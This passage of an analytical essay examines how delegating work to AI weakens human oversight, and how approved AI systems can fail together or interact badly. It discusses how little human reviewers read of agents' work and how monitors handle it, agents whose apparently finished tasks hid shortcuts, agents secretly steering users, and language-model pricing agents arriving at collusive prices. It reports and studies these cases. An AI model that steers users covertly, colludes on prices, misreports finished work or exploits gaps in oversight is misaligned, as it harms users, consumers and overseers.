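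Planting errors seems the most practical answer to the incentive problem, but it works only if the reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones. Also, nobody can plant a kind of failure they haven't thought of.

### Why delegation can jump

The discussion so far has assumed that the employer decides what the AI does, but many workers decide this themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and how carefully to check the system's output.

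In an illustrative example, a worker gains 8 points when a task succeeds and loses 6 when it fails. Working by hand succeeds 75% of the time and takes 1.45 points of effort, which leaves an average of 3.05 points. An AI system that succeeds 64% of the time and takes no effort yields 2.96, so the worker carries on by hand. If the system improves to 65%, it yields 3.10, and the worker hands over every task. A worker who is bad at spotting AI errors doesn't look for them, so the small improvement in the AI lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

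Small differences in checking ability can also change whether a worker delegates to the AI. If the task takes 1 point of effort, a worker who scores 0.35 on the model's scale of checking ability does everything by hand, while one who scores 0.36 gives everything to the AI and catches about 35% of its errors. The better checker gets slightly worse results, at 74%.

Both workers are acting sensibly, but a choice that suits the worker can hurt the organisation, because it has nearly twice as much at stake in each task and gives the worker's effort only 30% of its full weight. If the organisation had the same stakes as the worker and gave the worker's effort full weight, access to AI could not make it worse off in this model.

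The switch to delegation is sudden partly because the basic model assumes that the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the worker always does best by handing over everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty for heavy delegation, the worker hands over tasks more gradually, but can still hand over too many. They also show how to fit the model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases alone and on 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and they offer the example as an illustration rather than a test.

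Workers in the basic model also know how often the AI fails, but real workers have to estimate this. Someone who checks 500 outputs from a system with a 0.1% error rate has a 61% chance of finding no errors, and might reasonably conclude that the system makes none. When Huang and colleagues allow workers to overestimate the AI's reliability, the workers delegate too much in more situations.

A check may also benefit people other than the person who makes it. Suppose ten analysts rely on the same AI-written reports. Checking one report takes $5 of an analyst's time and saves each of the ten $1 in avoided mistakes, or $10 in total. The analyst who checks gets back only $1, so nobody checks. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes how individually sensible delegation can turn into such a prisoner's dilemma and lower everyone's standards of evidence. The dilemma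 can then become locked in as the lower standards become normal. Hila thinks that communication and institutional rules can prevent this. Ten colleagues could probably agree to take turns checking, but agreement would be much harder for thousands of strangers who rely on one another's unchecked work.

### What supervision looks like in practice

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. In some cases, an agent seemed to have completed a task, but a closer look revealed a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. Passi and Singh conclude that people can supervise an agent only if they know enough about what it can do, can see clearly enough what it is doing, have real control over it, and have time to step in.

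They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. Their fieldwork makes this plausible but doesn't measure it. The scientists they observed were looking for failures with tasks designed to reveal them, so an ordinary user with a deadline would probably catch fewer.

Even when people review a proposal, they may simply accept it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. These agents had a hidden aim, but people would presumably give at least as much weight to honest advice from an agent whose goals they had read and approved.

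People also defer to AI in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some cases, people asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and seemed to send its messages almost word for word. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me".

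The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because its data rarely showed what users did next. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave feedback may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that judges its product by customer approval will get no warning that people are deferring too much, and may even train its systems to encourage deference.

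### Handing over AI research

AI companies delegate more of their work to AI than almost anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* aims to show how much of the company's research AI now does and how well people oversee it. According to Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved the result. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

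The 26% figure is rough. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude study how staff did them. A separate Claude model then graded how automated each task was. Still, grading errors would have to be very large to account for the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

People read very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and human safety reviewers read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the flag rate that the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, so safety reviewers see at most about one in a million. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions go to further review. These figures exclude engineers' checks of their own agents'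 work, and nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week. A better measure would be how many serious problems get past both the monitors and the people. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the human reviewers and suggest testing them with planted flaws, much as Yin and colleagues propose.

Human checking probably fades more because of volume and speed than because of boredom. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond, so without the wait a session would take about a fifth of the time. The temptation to remove human checks also grows as more of the work is automated. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a day, and automation makes a step almost instant. Automating the first step shortens the project from ten days to nine, but automating the ninth cuts it from two days to one. The last human approval is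 therefore the most tempting to remove, even for a company with no competitors.

A person who stays involved may also be too slow. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and someone began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

People at these companies still set the overall direction of research and make the major decisions about what to train and release. Pistillo and colleagues expect that to change soon, and they mainly fear that a company will hand its research to a misaligned agent, which could then corrupt its successors. If people had read and approved every agent's goals, that danger would disappear, but honest mistakes in building and testing the next system could still happen, and staff might no longer understand the research well enough to notice them. OpenAI itself has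 warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

### When less checking is right

Besides taking time, checking can introduce errors, because reviewers sometimes overrule correct decisions. The models of pay above leave this out. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, catching 80% of the system's errors but wrongly overruling 2% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the number of errors from 1,000 to 380, but if it is wrong 1% of the time, review raises the number from 100 to 218. Below an error rate of about 2.4%, this reviewer does more harm than good, unless the errors caught are much more serious than the ones introduced.

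Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them, yet radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they didn't allow for how often they and the AI were looking at the same evidence.

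A tool can even make skilled reviewers worse. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a hospital would most want its best readers to catch the tool's mistakes.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) concludes that an organisation does best by letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people. People in the study made less effort when the AI was confident, so asking them to review those cases added little. Under this policy, people stop checking many cases by design, and the results improve.

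This argument is strong where an organisation can measure how often the system is right. It is weaker when conditions change, because a system can give high-confidence answers on kinds of cases it has never handled. An organisation that stops checking altogether stops learning how often its system fails. Reviewing a random sample of decisions takes little effort and helps the organisation keep track. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who reads 500 decisions a month will see about one error every two months. If the rate rises to 1%, that becomes about five a month.

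### The skill to take over

Checking a random sample of a system's work can reveal that the system has started to fail, but someone then has to do that work instead. People who have relied on AI for years may no longer be able to.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so the drop may have had another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three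 months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off. Lost skill or reduced attention would each be a problem for a hospital that expects its doctors to manage without the AI.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people need to keep a skill. In the model, a worker gains skill by handling cases in which the AI fails and loses skill on cases left to the AI. As failures become rarer, people must handle a larger share of all cases to stay competent. If one failure teaches as much as a worker forgets over ten cases left to the AI, people must handle half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, 91% when it fails 1%, and 99% when it fails 0.1%. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine cases in ten, which would defeat the purpose of having the AI.

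These figures assume that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper finds that if workers also learn something from cases the AI gets right, better AI still increases the practice they need, unless they learn equally from both kinds of case. The share of cases people must handle never rises above half if they learn a tenth as much from a case the AI gets right as from a failure, and 9% is enough if they learn just as much. A radiologist who reads a scan without help surely gets some practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth.

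A hospital could keep its radiologists competent by having them work without the AI for part of each week, which Wharton Human AI Research mentions as an option. But it would lose the AI's help every week to prepare for a failure that might never come. A manager who has not seen the system fail for years has much the same reason to cancel the practice as a reviewer has to stop reading the files. Proof that the system's goals are sound would give the manager another reason to cancel it.

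## How can many approved systems fail at the same time?

A hospital whose AI stops working can send its scans to another hospital, but only if the other hospital's AI is still working. Failures are correlated when systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This usually happens because the systems run on the same model, learn from the same data, depend on the same supplier or receive the same faulty update. Each system can still be accurate on its own and have goals that its principal has read and approved.

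### Five systems and a vote

Suppose a power company asks five AI systems whether it is safe to switch a line back on, and follows the majority. Each system is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, three or more are wrong together in about one in 100,000 cases, so the vote is wrong about a thousand times less often than any one system.

Now suppose that a fifth of each system's errors come from something all five share, such as a mistake in the maps they learned from. Each system is still wrong 1% of the time, but in one case in 500 the shared mistake makes all five give the same wrong answer. The majority therefore fails about once in 500 cases, or 200 times as often as before. Adding more systems with the same flaw doesn't help, because a hundred of them would also fail once in 500. Even if only one error in a hundred were shared, the majority would still fail about once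 in 9,000 cases.

Users may not notice that they share a weakness. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with an AI system that is down on 1% of days. If the outages are independent, about ten hospitals are affected on a typical day, and their neighbours can take the extra patients. If a fifth of the outages have a shared cause, about eight hospitals are affected on a typical day, but all 1,000 are affected on one day in 500. Each hospital's own record looks the same in both cases, so no hospital can detect the shared cause from its record alone. Choosing the most popular supplier creates an externality, because it makes a hospital less able to help its neighbours in an emergency.

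### One faulty file

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Staff had to repair many by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

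The fault did not involve AI. CrowdStrike's customers had good reason to accept its updates immediately, since new attacks can spread within hours. Some had set the program to stay one version behind as a precaution, but that setting did not cover its configuration files, so their computers crashed too.

When an AI company changes a model on its own servers, it can change the behaviour of thousands of customers' systems at once. The result may be harder to spot than a crash. A bank notices immediately when its computers stop working, but it might take years to notice that its model has started approving slightly worse loans.

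Outages that happen close together can also easily seem to share a cause when they don't. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Chance alone produces weeks like this. If large outages happened at random, once a week on average, about one year in six would include a calendar week with five or more.

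The failures may still have been loosely connected. Organisations have been rushing to patch security flaws that AI systems found, and patches can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of patching. Organisations under the same pressure can fail at around the same time even if they share no software.

### When better advice gives worse results

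Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when no system malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

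Take three applicants, one of them excellent and the other two worth nothing to either firm. In one standard model of ranking errors, each extra pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Suppose it makes a recruiter's ranking half as likely and the algorithm's 0.45 times as likely. A recruiter then puts the excellent applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring that applicant works out as follows:

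| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| The algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms use it. Both then do slightly worse than if neither had used it. The algorithm ranks the excellent applicant last 12.3% of the time, and when it does, neither firm hires that applicant. If each firm uses its own recruiter instead, both miss the excellent applicant only 11.6% of the time, because the second recruiter judges the applicants afresh.

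Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that with this kind of ranking error, however accurate the recruiters are, each firm would choose some more accurate algorithm even though they would all do better with recruiters. But the loss can be tiny. In one of their examples, three firms each get an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. In another, two firms lose about 4%. A much better algorithm removes the problem. For example, if the 0.45 in the example above were 0.4, both firms would gain by sharing the algorithm. Under another common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

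*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing their sources of advice selfishly still get at least half the total value they could have achieved by coordinating, however many firms and algorithms there are. The proof requires, roughly, that each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order. Without this condition, the loss has no limit. An algorithm might meet the condition for years and then stop meeting it, for instance if a recession makes borrowers who used to look safe the most likely to default. The everyday loss from monoculture therefore seems modest, and the larger worry is a rare error that all the firms make at the same time.

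### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The problem would be much smaller if rival companies' models made unrelated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a test with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

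When models were wrong, those from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. Some of this agreement may arise because certain mistakes are easier to make than others. The cause hardly matters to someone wrongly refused a loan by two banks, but it affects the remedy, because changing supplier won't make those mistakes less likely.

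Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rank real CVs in a simulated job market. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With independent rankings, the share would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error.

When models share mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

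The same problem affects AI systems that check other AI systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. Among ten judges based on small, openly available models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The five systems in the power company example have almost the same correlation, about 0.2.

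By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The ten judges count as about 3.5. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time on average. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4. A thousand judges with that correlation would count as fewer than two.

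Results for numerical estimates are similar. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key can also make every model look wrong at once, but removing the suspicious questions changed the errors only slightly.

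Even accurate correlations between pairs of models' errors don't show how often most of the models fail together. Suppose three models take a test of four questions. They all get the first question wrong, and each model gets a different one of the other three wrong. On a second four-question test, they all get the first question right, and a different pair of models gets each of the other three wrong. On both tests, every model gets half the questions wrong, and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But a majority vote gets one question wrong on the first test and three on the second.

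Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often a whole group fails at the same time. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key could account for much of the difference.

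The reported correlation is even higher for forecasts, but it is less reliable. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models 568 yes-or-no questions about real events and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any two models' errors on a question both include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found no sign that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

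Some models' errors are much more closely correlated than others'. On 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. An organisation that uses a second model to check the first could therefore catch many more errors with some pairs than with others, and it can't tell which pairs from the companies' names.

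### Programs written by different models

Software engineers have tried for decades to get reliable results by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of this idea with 27 programmers at two universities. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem.

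Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They collected 48 working versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five brands of coding agent had written the versions in three programming languages. When all 48 were run on the same million random inputs, two or more versions failed on 429 of them. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs.

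Many versions shared one mistake in geometry. The program has to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in different programming languages and in programs written by agents from different companies.

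Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But most of the benefit probably came from outvoting one very bad version that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions make.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the improvement was less than a quarter of what independent failures would have allowed. Failures coincided even more on extreme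 inputs, such as the largest number a program must handle, where a backup would be most useful.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. But Nogueira's study looked at which tests a program fails, while Kim's looked at which wrong answer a model picks from a list. Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest judges shared the most errors, which fits Kim's results better. It is still unclear whether models will become more alike as they improve.

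### Why a second supplier may not be enough

Systems from two different suppliers can have a lot in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists public training data, descent from the same older model, similar training methods and the same software tools. Both systems may also work from the same written instructions, and a mistake in those instructions will pass every check that relies on them.

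Systems with nothing in common can still fail together because some tasks are hard for everyone. Suppose one AI system writes 100 programs and a rival company's system reviews them. Neither makes mistakes on the 80 easy programs. On the 20 hard ones, the writer leaves a flaw half the time and the reviewer misses half of the flaws, so five flawed programs get through. A manager who tested the systems separately would find that the writer gets 10% of programs wrong and that the reviewer misses 10% of flaws planted evenly across all 100. Multiplying those rates would lead the manager to expect only one flawed program to get through.

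To detect this, Ghanem proposes that the manager compare how often the reviewer misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses planted ones. If the systems are independent, the two rates are the same. In this example they are 50% and 10%, so the reviewer misses the writer's flaws five times as often as the separate tests implied. The manager would have to repeat the measurement whenever either supplier changed its model.

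Shared data can also leave every model with the same gap. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a small group of qualified applicants who are absent from the training data. Suppose such a group makes up 1% of loan applicants and five banks train their models on the same 100 random records. The chance that those records include nobody from the group is 37%, and all five banks may then turn the whole group away. If each bank collected its own 100 records, the chance that all five sets would lack the group would be 0.7%.

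But the banks would do even better to pool their 500 records. The chance that they all miss the group would still be 0.7%, but otherwise every bank would see it, not just one or two. Cohen and colleagues prove that some shared failures can't be reduced without more data, however developers train several models on the data they have. Shared failures therefore sometimes come from having too little data rather than from sharing it.

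### What financial authorities have said

A bank can usually absorb its own bad loans. But if many banks use models that underestimate the same risk, they lose money at the same time. If they all then try to sell, falling prices can make their losses worse. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It added that an outage at one of a few AI suppliers could threaten the whole financial system if firms couldn't switch quickly.

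Regulators don't yet have a clear picture of the problem. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most of these authorities were still at an early stage of tracking how firms use AI and which suppliers they depend on.

They have also been slow to use some of their powers. Since January 2025, British regulators have been able to supervise technology companies that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. A year later the Treasury had designated none, as a committee of MPs complained in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee also wanted regulators to run stress tests built around AI. The European Union's financial supervisors moved faster, designating 19 critical suppliers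 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Supervising suppliers separately may make each one less likely to fail, but it won't show whether their models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations that publish model rankings should also track shared errors. This would take little extra work, since these organisations already ask every model the same questions. Regulators could ask for the same analysis on tasks that matter to banks.

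### Diversity and its price

Organisations could reduce this risk by using different systems, but some would then have to use the second-best one. Suppose the best diagnostic system is wrong 1% of the time and its nearest rival 2%. If half of all hospitals switch from the best system to the rival, the average error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, but a fault in one system leaves half the hospitals working. The hospitals that switch make all the extra mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to other hospitals' patients, so each hospital would rather that others switched. A regulator could cap each supplier's market share, but this would force some hospitals to give worse care when neither system has a fault.

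The same trade-off appears when one organisation combines several models. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, which raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one test, a vote among all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three of the strong judges alone. On a safety test, where the strong judges had less of an advantage, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each developer, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

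Buyers also need to know which differences between models matter. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by measuring how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers together. The program saves more when the models share patterns in how they write. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as many shared wrong answers beyond chance as the pairs that differed least. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not show this drop. Regulators and customers could use the method because it needs no access to a model's internals, but nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable.

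A different kind of check may be more useful than another AI model. Ghanem recommends conventional tools that test for particular faults by fixed rules, and mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. These don't share a language model's blind spots, but they cover only the faults they were designed to find, and they can't show whether the specification was right.

Staged updates cost less than maintaining several systems. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when an update blocks a new attack, waiting leaves the other 99% of machines exposed for that hour. Staging also catches only faults that show up quickly. If the economy is growing, a lending model that fails in a recession will pass an hour's trial, and probably a year's.

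Manual fallback works against faults that nobody foresaw, if staff have kept the skill to take over. But organisations tend to plan as if only their own systems will fail. A hospital may expect to hire temporary radiologists if its AI goes down, and a bank may have a contract with a second supplier. If a thousand hospitals call the same agencies on the same morning, most will get nobody, and the second supplier may not have the computing capacity to take on every bank at once.

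## How can approved systems interact to produce a result nobody chose?

Systems can also do harm together even when none of them is faulty. For example, two online booksellers might offer the same rare book. The first owns a copy, and its program sets the price 1% below the other seller's. The second has no copy and plans to buy the first seller's if it gets an order, so its program charges 25% more than the first. Each rule makes sense on its own. But each time the two programs update, the price rises by about 24%, because 0.99 × 1.25 is 1.2375. A $20 book costs about $168 after ten rounds and about $1,400 after twenty.

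This is feedback, in which one system's output changes another's input and the effect returns to the first system. Whether the price rises or falls depends on the two percentages multiplied together, and each seller knows only its own. No test of one bookseller's program would reveal this problem, because the program does exactly what its owner wants. By contrast, a careful enough test of one system can reveal a mistake that it shares with others, for instance because they run on the same model.

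### The crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known case of feedback between programs occurred in the American stock market. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures trading, published a joint report on it in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account and analyses records of the individual trades.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already unsettled, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

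Heavy trading doesn't always mean many willing buyers, so the program's rule of selling a lot only when others are trading a lot can be less cautious than it sounds. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

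A simplified calculation shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and the program adds its 9%:

| Times each contract the program sells changes hands | Total volume per minute settles at | Program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | No limit | No limit |

If each contract sold leads to more than about 11 trades, each minute's selling creates enough volume to trigger even more selling in the next. The real market was more complicated because other traders were also reacting to the falling price, but volume during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

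By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The remaining buy orders were less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. In individual securities, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, although most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

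The selling program's purpose was simple and visible to anyone at the fund. The trading firms' programs were more complicated, but their behavior can also be explained without hidden goals. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these programs often took the last few contracts available at a given price, just ahead of slower traders. This slightly speeds up price changes on a calm day, but makes a fall steeper when buyers are scarce. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

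Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the official account unconvincing. Bart Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against a trader, including fraud and market manipulation, so the crash may not have resulted only from interactions between legitimate trading programs. It also seems fair to blame the fund for setting no minimum price, but the same instruction would probably have done little harm on a day with plenty of buyers, and the fund could not see how other firms' programs would respond to it.

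### High prices without an agreement

Hardly anyone involved in the crash can have wanted it. Pricing programs can also interact in a way that benefits their owners but harms customers.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply. If each seller sets the price that is best for itself given what the others charge, all four charge $1.33 and earn about 8 cents per potential customer. If all four charge $2.05, as a monopolist would, they earn 20 cents each. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns 34 cents, a gain of 14 cents. But if the others respond by returning to $1.33, the seller earns 12 cents less in every later round than it would have at $2.05, so two rounds of retaliation outweigh the gain.

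When firms keep prices high in this way without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it is unclear whether the law covers programs that arrive at high prices separately.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program starts out knowing nothing, tries different prices and keeps track of which ones are profitable. They also learned to punish a price cut for a while before returning to the high price. Later researchers questioned the result. Some found that apparent collusion could arise because the programs hadn't tried enough alternatives, and others found that it depended on what the programs learned from. Q-learning was also slow and costly to train, and competitors could easily exploit it, so firms had little reason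 to use it.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They instructed the models in ordinary English to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The models could communicate only through their prices, but prices still ended up above the competitive level.

Small changes to the wording of the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised the prices it set. Plans to avoid retaliation therefore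 helped cause the high prices. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the results also hold for the much more capable GPT-5.2.

A firm's managers could read and approve all of these instructions. Honest reasoning doesn't prevent the outcome either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models, and the most collusive one accurately reported its cooperative intentions.

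### What happens when sellers differ?

Most of the early experiments gave every seller the same program, which real markets seldom do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" seller in their experiments cares about future profits as well as immediate ones:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
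|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Having more than three sellers weakened collusion, as did most differences between the sellers. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

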